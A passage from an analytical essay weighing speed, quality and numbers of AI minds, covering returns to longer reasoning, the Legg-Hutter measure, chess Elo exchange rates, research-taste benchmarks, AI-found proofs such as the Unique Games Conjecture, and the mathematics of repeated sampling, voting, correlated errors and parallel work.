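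Amdahl's law is limited as a forecasting tool because it assumes the job stays the same. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people who get a faster machine usually give it a bigger job. A researcher who thinks 100 times faster could finish the 100-day project in 10.9 days, or could keep to the original schedule and fit 9,000 days' worth of thought into the 90 days set aside for thinking. They might then design experiments that settle more questions at once, or discover that some experiments are unnecessary, which would also shorten the waiting. How much this is worth depends on how far answers improve when a mind thinks for longer.

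### What longer thinking buys

Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares a language model to an employee writing a report for a client. With ten minutes, the employee has to write down whatever comes to mind. With 100 or 1,000 minutes, they can criticize the first draft, move things around and show the client only the final version. Reasoning models use extra tokens in much the same way. A faster model can write more of them before a deadline, so its answers can be better as well as earlier.

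Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic*, a comparison of that company's models from November 2026, shows how much better. Each model has several effort settings, which control how much it thinks and writes before it finishes. The score combines nine tests covering subjects such as programming, physics and office work. These are the results for the two strongest models:

| Effort setting | Fable 5.2: score | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Opus 5.5: score | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
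|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | 5.5 | $3.10 | 35 | 3.1 | $0.98 |
| Medium | 56 | 6.5 | $3.80 | 48 | 7.0 | $2.45 |
| High | 62 | 15.1 | $9.08 | 52 | 9.4 | $3.46 |
| Extra high | 62 | 24.4 | $14.83 | 57 | 16.2 | $6.05 |
| Maximum | 65 | 41.8 | $26.54 | 59 | 25.2 | $10.04 |

The minutes cover only the time the model spends writing, because Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines time per task as the number of tokens written divided by writing speed. Any time spent waiting for other software would be additional.

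Both models gain from thinking longer, but with diminishing returns. If the gains were logarithmic, every doubling of thinking time would add the same number of points, so going from 10 minutes to 20 would help as much as going from 20 to 40. Over the whole range, Opus 5.5 gains about eight points per doubling and Fable 5.2 about four. But Opus 5.5's returns diminish faster than logarithmically, falling from 11 points per doubling between the low and medium settings to only three between the last two. Fable 5.2's gains are more erratic, with none from high to extra high.

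Ord had read earlier results pessimistically. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a preview of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had written as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes. He also argued that longer thinking is a poor substitute for more training, because a company pays for training once but for thinking every time anyone uses the model. He estimated that getting the benefit of ten times as much training from longer thinking makes each use ten times as expensive.

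Ord estimates that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the computing power of the last. On this account, a model would need 10,000 times as much computation per task to match two more such steps just by thinking longer. A system that might have cost a dollar an hour would then cost $10,000 an hour, far more than the people it was meant to replace.

The strongest evidence on the other side is how much Opus 5.5 gains from a modest amount of extra time. With eight times as much thinking, its score rises from 35 to 59, a larger difference than the 15 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 at their best settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, gains even more, rising from 26 to 55 with about 13 times as much thinking, which puts it above Fable 5.1's best score. These gains cost a few dollars per task, not thousands. A single index can't prove Ord's exchange rate wrong,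 especially since its points have no fixed meaning, but gains this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that longer thinking is mostly waste.

Costs have also fallen quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped five- to tenfold a year since 2023, or about 13-fold by another measure. If prices dropped tenfold a year, Ord's factor of 10,000 would be gone in four years. Ord expected prices to fall, and thought the speed of the decline would determine when such systems began to affect society.

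Newer models also need less thinking to get the same result. Fable 5.1 scored 49 at its maximum setting, taking about 22 minutes and costing $13. Fable 5.2, released two months later, scored 54 at its lowest setting, taking five and a half minutes and costing $3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beats its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points on the company's own test of professional work while writing 22% fewer tokens.

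This is consistent with the flattening curve, because better training moves the whole curve upwards while each model's own returns still diminish. The upward movement is relevant to predicting what a laboratory will be able to do next year, but not to estimating what a *faster* version of the same model would be worth.

The table gives a rough answer to the second question. In fast mode, Fable 5.2 could finish a task at maximum effort in about 17 minutes, close to the 15 it normally needs at high effort. It would score 65 instead of 62, so a 2.5-fold speed-up adds three points in nearly the same time. If every charge doubles in fast mode, the task costs about $53 instead of $9. That is too expensive for routine work, but perhaps not for a problem where one correct answer is worth millions and is easy to check. The index is a poor guide to value in such cases, because the few extra problems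 solved could include the valuable one.

These figures cannot establish the value of a 10,000-fold speed-up, which is more than 13 doublings, because the settings for Opus 5.5 cover only three. Results for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the current Claude models, suggest that the gains can run out early. Haiku scores 19 at its lowest setting and 35 at extra high, but the maximum setting takes over 50% longer and adds only one more point. That leaves it 18 points behind Fable 5.2's score at five and a half minutes. By Hutter's reasoning about algorithms that level off, most of the difference between these two models is one of quality, and running Haiku faster would not remove it. Using the time better, with notes, fresh starts and outside checks, might raise Haiku's limit, but the effort settings alone do not test that.

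## How to recognise and measure a quality advantage

The difference in quality between Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 is far smaller than the one Bostrom meant. Nobody has yet met a mind that surpasses people as people surpass dogs, so he argued by analogy that such a mind is possible.

### Two analogies

The first analogy is with other animals. Chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins have large brains and live in groups, but none of them keeps records, builds instruments or makes plans for the next decade. Speeding up a chimpanzee would presumably help no more than speeding up Vinge's dog, and having a hundred chimpanzees work together would help no more than that. Yet the human brain is only about three times as big as a chimpanzee's and has a very similar design. If a modest biological change made so much difference once, a better design might do so again.

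However, much of what separates people from chimpanzees is knowledge that earlier generations accumulated, so the comparison is partly between societies. Bostrom replies that even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond those of any other animal, which suggests that the individual brain matters a great deal. He concedes in a footnote that this is hard to interpret, because such a band still inherits what its ancestors learned. The analogy does support the claim that a difference in individual ability can be enormously valuable if it lets a group start accumulating knowledge. But people can already do that, and a further improvement might not have a comparable effect. Hutter sees no good argument that people are already close to the best that any mind could do, though he cannot rule it out.

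Bostrom's second analogy is with people who lack one ability. Someone with congenital amusia can be capable in other respects but unable to recognise or hum a simple tune. Bostrom infers that such skills depend on specialised circuits in the brain. If so, there may be useful circuits that no human has, and nobody would notice they were missing. He compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and suggests that philosophy has made slow progress because the human brain is unsuited to it.

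This is good evidence that general intelligence does not automatically make up for a missing ability. It is weaker evidence that there are talents all people lack, since slow progress in philosophy could have other explanations, such as questions that have no answers. People can also work around a missing ability. A person with amusia could identify a tune by measuring the pitch of each note and looking up the sequence in a catalogue. This would work, but slowly, so the apparent gap in quality would become a gap in speed.

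### The universality objection

If every gap can be closed like this, quality superintelligence may not be a separate form. Given enough time, people can carry out any computation with paper and pencil, so they could follow a superintelligence's program and work out whatever it can. They would then differ from it only in speed and memory.

The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any being can understand. On this view, the one great step is from minds that cannot create explanations to minds that can, and people have already taken it. The gap between people and chimpanzees would then be the only one of its kind, and computers could extend human speed and memory as far as necessary.

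The argument from paper and pencil is correct, but it makes little practical difference. Suppose the superintelligence is a language model with 100 billion weights. Writing one token takes about 200 billion additions and multiplications. If each took ten seconds by hand, a person would need more than 60,000 years per token. The person would also need the superintelligence's program. Finding that program is a different task from carrying it out, and anyone who has it already has a superintelligence.

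Without the program, people have to search for an answer by their own methods. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and an expert sees ten plausible options at each. There are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences. A mind with good enough judgement to narrow each choice to two has only about a million to try. To keep up by trying everything, the expert would have to think 95 trillion times faster. Real experts abandon most bad paths early, so the true ratio would be much smaller, but it would still grow with the number of steps. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic field, including chess, and that most advances have come from searching more efficiently.

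Memory also matters, because people can keep only four or five items in mind at once, and a machine's working memory could be vastly larger. People can write the rest down, but they must still bring the right items to mind together to notice a connection. A hundred facts can form about 3.9 million sets of four and 186 billion sets of eight. A defender of Deutsch can answer that people overcome this limit by inventing concepts. Once a mathematician has learned what a "group" is, a page of definitions takes up one place in memory instead of many.

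Learning those concepts takes years, however. If an idea depends on mastering eight subjects, and each takes five years, a person would spend a whole career preparing, while a language model starts with all eight. This doesn't refute Deutsch, whose claim is about what people could understand given unlimited time. But forecasting is about what will happen by a given date, so it depends much less on whether speed could ever make up for a difference in quality than on whether that would take ten times the speed or 95 trillion times.

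### The Legg-Hutter measure

A general measure of intelligence might seem to settle such questions. In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, made up of a world and a rule for giving rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and the result lies between 0 and 1.

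The formula depends only on which actions the agent chooses. In its basic setting, the environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a century to choose gets the same score as one that makes the same choice in a second. If each action has a deadline, a faster computer can raise the score, as a better method would. A thousand copies that act through a single channel count as one agent. The score therefore ranks systems by what they achieve, but doesn't show whether an advantage comes from speed, numbers or quality.

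The size of a difference in score also means little. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* approaches a perfect score of 1, and notes that the scale 1/(1 − *I*) would work equally well. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 looks trivial on the first scale but is a jump from 100 to 1,000 on the second. Both scales rank systems in the same order. Nobody can compute the true score. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, also acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems that have to be useful in ours.

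### Exchange rates in chess

Chess offers a more practical unit. In the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. One can then ask how much extra thinking time the weaker player would need to draw level.

Chess programmers have long used a rule of thumb that doubling a program's thinking time adds very roughly 60 points to its rating, and less when it already has plenty of time. The table compares a constant gain of 60 points per doubling with a gain that starts at 60 and shrinks by a tenth with each further doubling. The one-tenth rate is an assumption chosen for illustration.

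| Rating gap | Extra time needed, constant gains | Extra time needed, shrinking gains |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 10 times | 14 times |
| 400 points | 100 times | 1,400 times |
| 800 points | 10,000 times | No amount is enough |

With shrinking gains, the total can never exceed 600 points, so extra time can make up for a small gap in quality but not a large one. It would be hard to tell from the first few doublings alone which column applied.

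Weaker human chess players seem to need a lot of extra time to match stronger ones. In 1996 the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon reported that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played only slightly worse when he faced about half a dozen strong opponents at once and had far less time for each move. They concluded that his strength came more from recognising positions than from looking ahead. Extra time mainly helps with looking ahead, so it would not make an average player as strong as Kasparov.

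Helpers have the same problem if they all fail to recognise the same things. In 1999 Kasparov played a single game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move and heard suggestions from several strong young players. Kasparov won in 62 moves. One game is weak evidence, and voting is a crude way to combine so many people's efforts, but the result suggests that adding players is an inefficient substitute for skill in chess.

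### An exchange rate for research

Research has no rating system, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something similar for research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It tested the experimental part of that skill, which is how well a researcher with a fixed problem designs experiments and learns from the results. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and protecting a model against hostile prompts.

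The model under test, the "Researcher", describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the "Coder", writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor within a total of 120 hours. The 24 human experts worked with the same Coder under the same limits, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard.

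Jaffe and Sherburn call their exchange rate the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 processor hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 17 hours to reach the score the best expert reached in 40. The interval is wide mainly because results varied so much between tasks.

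A multiplier of 2.3 is most useful when faster thinking would save little time. The engineer with one week of preparation and a three-week training run could finish at most 1.33 times as fast by thinking faster. If better choices shortened the training run by a factor of 2.3, the whole project would take 2.3 weeks instead of four, a speed-up of 1.7 without any faster thinking.

But part of the measured taste may come from speed. The budget limits the processor time that experiments use, but not how much the model can think within the 120 hours. To measure the effect of extra thinking, the researchers kept an older model, Opus 5.0, from going idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This made Opus 5.0 an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as it was at its normal maximum effort, although the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes the possibility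 of no gain. It also made the older model statistically level with Opus 5.5, at 42% higher total cost. Extra thinking therefore seems able to close the gap between these two models at a moderate cost.

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, compared with the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Models are rapidly getting better at reaching an expert's result early, but are improving more slowly at going beyond it. By the test of whether a system levels off, the final result is the better indicator of quality, so using the three-month figure as the growth rate of machine insight overstates that growth.

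Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having another model sort 540 of the submissions by novelty. Most either followed a known recipe or combined published parts. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts invented no new components either. Finding none in 540 submissions is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 180, so the test cannot rule out rare inventions. However, Opus 5.5 evidently did not need any to beat the experts.

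The tasks favoured machines in one respect, because each gave quick and reliable scores. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison was harsh on Opus 5.0 because the experts had worked with the scores. The strongest experts also took more care to rule out chance results. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

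*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the other part of research taste by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and the results were less impressive. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 clearly agreed with the researchers less often than they agreed with one another, and perhaps not much more often than guessing would. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also disagree with them, so agreement is an imperfect standard. But Fable 5's disagreements have not yet been shown to be right, whereas Opus 5.5's experiments produced measurable results.

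### The Unique Games proof

No research model in TasteVal invented anything, but an internal OpenAI model did in October 2026, when it proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002.

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns systems of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns. It states that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a huge class of problems that researchers believe to be hard turns out to be easy. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes four papers by human mathematicians that together got about halfway to a proof, after years in which some experts thought the conjecture was false.

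A proof of this kind rewrites a problem already known to be hard as a system of such equations. It replaces each part of a solution with a long, redundant code that the equations can test. A correct code must pass nearly every test, and a false one must fail nearly all of them. Researchers had tried two standard codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck with both. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, says the AI's proof introduces a completely new construction. She calls it "Hadamard with a noise test" in a talk summary that her husband reproduced in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026). This construction adds random noise that rarely disturbs a correct code but exposes a large class of false ones.

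*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 groups of results that OpenAI published on the same day, also classes this device as new. The survey's grades come from AI readings of the proofs, and "new" means that the reading found no precedent, so Moshkovitz's judgement is better evidence. Xie also notes that the new code let the proof use an existing theorem unchanged. The model therefore supplied the missing part of an argument that people had largely developed.

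It is unclear whether people could have found the proof with more time. They had tried for 24 years, which makes this a stronger case for quality than the port of Bun, which people could plainly have done given more time. But they had also come closer over those years, and once the proof existed, they could follow it. Within about a month, Moshkovitz was lecturing on the construction, after studying it with Khot, other specialists and GPT-6 Astra. A dog could never understand a human proof, so whatever advantage the model had was much smaller than the one in Bostrom's animal analogy. On this point, the evidence so far favours Deutsch.

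Other AI proofs of 2026 depend less on a new idea. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom explains that people missed the disproof because finding it would have meant spending a long time on the problem, assuming Erdős was wrong, trying to carry his construction over into number theory, and knowing a specialised part of that subject well. Bloom credits the AI with superhuman patience and wide technical knowledge, which fits the argument about learning time. But another mathematician, Will Sawin, says it was not obvious to any human why the decisive step should work.

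The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, more mathematicians like Balaban could have replaced whatever the AI contributed. Aaronson thinks that, given some more years, people would very likely have proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing that he helped to pose. Witten and Aaronson are judging with hindsight, but both know these problems unusually well.

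### A new idea or a wider search?

The model may have found its new code by trying a great many possibilities. OpenAI did search widely across problems. *New Math from OpenAI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, and published 372 groups of results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that about half of the 722 manuscripts were unverified at release, although the Unique Games proof came with a computer-checked version. A success rate of about 9% on open problems is far too high for luck. Anyone who tries 4,000 problems can choose the most impressive successes afterwards, which explains why the model solved these problems and not others, but not how it solved any one of them.

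The search within each problem is more relevant, and it seems to have been fairly small. Mowshowitz gives an average of three hours of computing per solution. One copy writing 100 tokens per second would produce about 800,000 words in that time, which would take a person 90 hours to say aloud. If the three hours covered a thousand copies working in parallel, they would have produced 45 working years of talk. That is still probably less than specialists have spent on the Unique Games Conjecture. The earlier results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* used roughly $2,000 of tokens in total, or about $200 per problem. The much-publicised result on the Navier–Stokes equations, however, took a large swarm of agents.

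These are averages over the successful cases, and the Unique Games proof may have needed far more. Some of the search may also have happened during training, which can store in the weights what would otherwise take a long time to work out. But a mind that gained its judgement this way still has it. People also find ideas by trying possibilities, and a higher-quality mind needs to try fewer. Judging quality from a new idea therefore requires knowing how many attempts it took, and on the available figures there were too few for brute force.

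Most of the results Xie examined are less original than the new code. The most common pattern was an established method used in a new setting. For example, the model applied a theorem from 1983 to a question in group theory. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the major frameworks of modern mathematics. Some of the model's techniques do appear useful beyond their original proofs. Xie has already adapted a lemma in one proof from logic circuits with three layers to circuits with any fixed number of layers above two. Luck could account for one useful tool, but it would be a poor explanation for a system that regularly produced tools for other people's work.

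The best test would be to give the same problems to a weaker model with much more compute. Mowshowitz quotes one user whose agents, running publicly available models, had already solved some of the 372, so those did not require OpenAI's internal model. Nobody has reported the same for the Unique Games Conjecture. If an older model found the new code after a thousand times as many attempts, the newer model's advantage would be equivalent to that increase in attempts. If the older model's attempts stopped improving short of a proof, as Haiku's scores level off, more time or extra copies could not make up for the newer model's advantage.

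## How much more copies can add in theory

If an older model needs a thousand attempts to match one attempt by a newer model, a thousand copies of the older model could in principle make those attempts at the same time. How much the copies achieve depends on how the task combines their efforts. Extra copies help a great deal if only one of them has to succeed, and much less if they have to vote on an answer or divide up a single job.

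### Repeated attempts

In the simplest case, every member tries the whole problem and a single success is enough. Copies of one model can do this because a language model normally picks each token partly at random, so its attempts differ. If each of *n* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability of at least one success is therefore

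1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A hundred attempts produce one success on average, but the chance is below 100% because some sets of 100 produce several successes and others produce none.

*Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) used this formula to test whether people in groups gain anything from working together. It reanalysed an experiment in which students tried three puzzles, either alone or in groups of four. On one puzzle, 3 of 21 individuals succeeded, so four people who never spoke would include at least one solver 46% of the time. Three of the five groups solved it, which is not significantly more than 46%. On another puzzle, no individual succeeded but three groups did, so working together must have helped those groups. Lorge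 and Solomon suggest that such puzzles have stages and a group can succeed when different members solve different stages.

Dividing a problem into stages can help a group more than adding members. Suppose a problem has two stages and each member has a 10% chance of solving each one, and so a 1% chance of solving the whole problem. If a hundred members work separately, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the group can recognise a correct first stage, and everyone then starts the second stage from it, 15 members do equally well and 100 almost never fail.

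The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every problem. Suppose instead that a model has a 2% chance at half the problems and no chance at the rest. Its average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each problem now solve only 43% of them, and no number of attempts can solve more than half. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that using an average success rate in the formula always overstates the result when difficulty varies. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from MATH, a test of competition mathematics, 27% of the time. By the formula, ten attempts should solve 96% of them. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

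### Recognising the right answer

Having a right answer among many attempts is useful only if someone can find it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) had a model try to repair real software faults and used each program's own tests to identify the repairs that worked. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

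MATH had no such check. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the group still had to choose one answer to submit, either by taking the most common one or by having another model score them. The better method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry (2026)* reports the same pattern on a smaller scale. Doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with a right answer from 60% to 69%, but the accuracy of the chosen answer stayed at 38%.

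An imperfect check also sets a limit. Let *s* be the probability that the check accepts an attempt, and *a* the probability that the attempt is both accepted and right. If the group submits one of the accepted answers at random, Iyengar shows that its chance of being right is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but leave *a*/*s* unchanged. Suppose *p* is 1% and the check accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Wrong answers are 99 times as common, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong, and even a million attempts give only about a 50% chance of success. If the check accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, the limit rises to 91%. Harder problems need a more accurate check. Extra attempts therefore help more in formal mathematics, where a proof checker accepts almost nothing false, than in business strategy, where testing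 a plan may take years of trading.

People have the same difficulty. The University of Oregon's course notes *Group Problem Solving* say that one member with the right answer can usually persuade the group when the solution to a puzzle is obvious once seen. On other problems, the group tends to accept a right answer only if at least two members reach it. If 100 members each independently have a 1% chance of solving the problem, needing two solvers cuts the group's chance of success from 63% to 26%.

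### Voting

When there is no way to check the answers, members can vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed when this helps. His jury theorem assumes that members choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and that each has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows (keeping the number odd to avoid ties), but if *p* is below one half, it falls toward 0. This happens because the share of correct votes in a large group settles close to *p*, and the majority is right when that share is above one half.

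| Each member is right | Vote of 11 is right | Vote of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 51% of the time | 53% | 58% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any other, even without a majority. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a very small model at each of 500 mathematics problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on 45%, because its mistakes were spread over many different answers. Voting lowers accuracy when the mistakes are concentrated on one answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among 101 copies is right only about 11% of the time, compared with 30% for a single copy. The probability that at least one of the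 101 copies is right is almost 100%.

Condorcet's conclusion that a huge group is almost infallible depends on the jurors' errors being independent, which is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not ensure this. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lies convincingly, many of them will make the same mistake. Their errors may be independent within each kind of case, misleading or not, but most jurors are wrong in the misleading cases, so adding more jurors there makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

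For example, suppose each member is right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, and 30% of the time on the fifth, where the evidence is misleading. Each member's average accuracy is 62%. A very large group is right on the first four and wrong on the fifth, so its accuracy rises from 62% to 80% and stops there. If each member were instead right 62% of the time on every question, a very large group would almost never be wrong.

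### Shared errors

The usual measure of this problem is the correlation between two members' errors, ρ. It is 0 if one member's mistakes give no information about another's, and 1 if both always make the same mistakes. The average of *n* independent judgements, each with variance *v*, has variance *v*/*n*. When errors are correlated, every pair of members adds some variance that does not cancel, and the total becomes *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. That is the variance one would get from a smaller number of independent members:

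effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, a thousand members are worth about two independent ones. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of only 0.1, a group of any size is worth at most ten independent members. Survey statisticians have long used the formula to account for similar answers from people in the same household.

Different AI models' errors are highly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, on 1,000 examples that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already worth 1.96. The nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% if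 their errors had been independent. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

Closely related models share more of their mistakes. *SynthAVE (2026)*, a study of labelling products for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* compared two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Copies of a single model have even more in common, since they share every weight.

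The effective number applies to averages, only roughly to votes, and not at all to tasks where one success is enough. Bay and Yearick estimate a correlation of 0.48 between attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, because the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. For measuring its average score, any number of attempts per problem is therefore worth at most about two independent ones. Two independent attempts, each with a 27% chance of success, would include a right answer 47% of the time, but 10,000 real attempts include one for 98% of the problems. A thousand similar copies are therefore poor at judging a question together, but they can still be good at searching for an answer if something else checks what they find.

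### The best of many attempts

Most real work has better and worse results, not just right and wrong ones. Suppose a group makes *n* attempts and can tell which is best. If the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the best of them should exceed the average by about

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.5264<sup>1/*n*</sup>)

standard deviations. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a fraction into the point on the curve that has that fraction of results below it. Chen and Tyler (1999) devised this approximation, which is within about 0.02 of the exact value for ten attempts or more. The exact values are 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million. The first hundred attempts therefore gain more than the next 999,900.

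This makes extra copies an inefficient substitute for quality. If one model's average attempt is two standard deviations better than another's, the weaker model needs about 27 attempts for its best to match an average attempt by the stronger one. It needs about 440 if the gap is three standard deviations, 18,500 if it is four, and two million if it is five. The owner of the stronger model can also run copies. To match the best of 100 attempts by a model two standard deviations ahead, the weaker model needs about 180,000 attempts.

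Extra copies help less when their attempts are correlated. If all attempts share part of their quality, only the rest varies, and the gain from picking the best one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between attempts. With ρ = 0.5, the best of 10,000 attempts is 2.7 standard deviations above the average, only slightly better than the best of 100 independent attempts.

But the normal distribution may be the wrong assumption for research, because it makes extreme results very rare. If each doubling of value instead makes an idea four times rarer, with no upper limit, then the best of 10,000 ideas is worth about ten times as much as the best of 100. Anyone who expects large gains from sheer numbers of AI researchers should therefore say how unequal they think the value of ideas is, and how the group would recognise the best one before spending years on it.

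### Dividing one job

So far each member has worked on the whole problem. Members who divide a job have to coordinate, and if everyone deals with everyone else, *n* members have

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

links between them. Each member has *n* − 1 partners, and dividing by two avoids counting every link twice. Ten workers have 45 links, the 64 copies that ported Bun would have had 2,016, and a thousand workers would have 499,500.

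Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and every pair of members has a link that takes ten minutes of both members' time each week. A team of 25 then spends a tenth of its hours on coordination. Output peaks at about 120 members, who spend half their time coordinating, and a team of 241 spends all its time that way. Organizations avoid this by limiting who deals with whom. If each worker except the one at the top reports to one superior, a thousand workers need only 999 links, but news then has to pass through several people and may arrive late or garbled.

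Some divided jobs also require every part to be right. The University of Oregon's *Task performance*, another set of course notes, calls such tasks "conjunctive" and says that the worst member determines the result. If each of *n* parts is right with probability *p*, the whole is right with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With 64 parts that are each 99% likely to be right, the whole is only 53% likely to be right. This is why tests and reviewers were essential to dividing the work in the Bun port.

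Forecasters often summarize all the losses from working together in a single number, the *parallelization exponent* λ. By definition, *n* workers together produce

*n*<sup>λ</sup>

times as much as one worker in the same wall-clock time. If λ is 1, they lose nothing. A thousand workers do the work of about 126 when λ = 0.7 and of about 32 when λ = 0.5. The futurist Ramez Naam turns the formula round to show how many more workers it takes to double output: four times as many when λ = 0.5, 32 times when it is 0.2 and 1,024 times when it is 0.1.

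The exponent λ also shows how many copies match a given increase in speed. At λ = 0.5, one worker who is 32 times as fast matches a thousand ordinary ones. The fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 writes up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token. At that top speed, it costs as much per hour as five ordinary copies, which together produce 5<sup>λ</sup> times as much as one. That equals 2.5 when λ is about 0.57, so the five copies produce more than fast mode for the same money only on jobs that divide well enough for λ to be higher than this.

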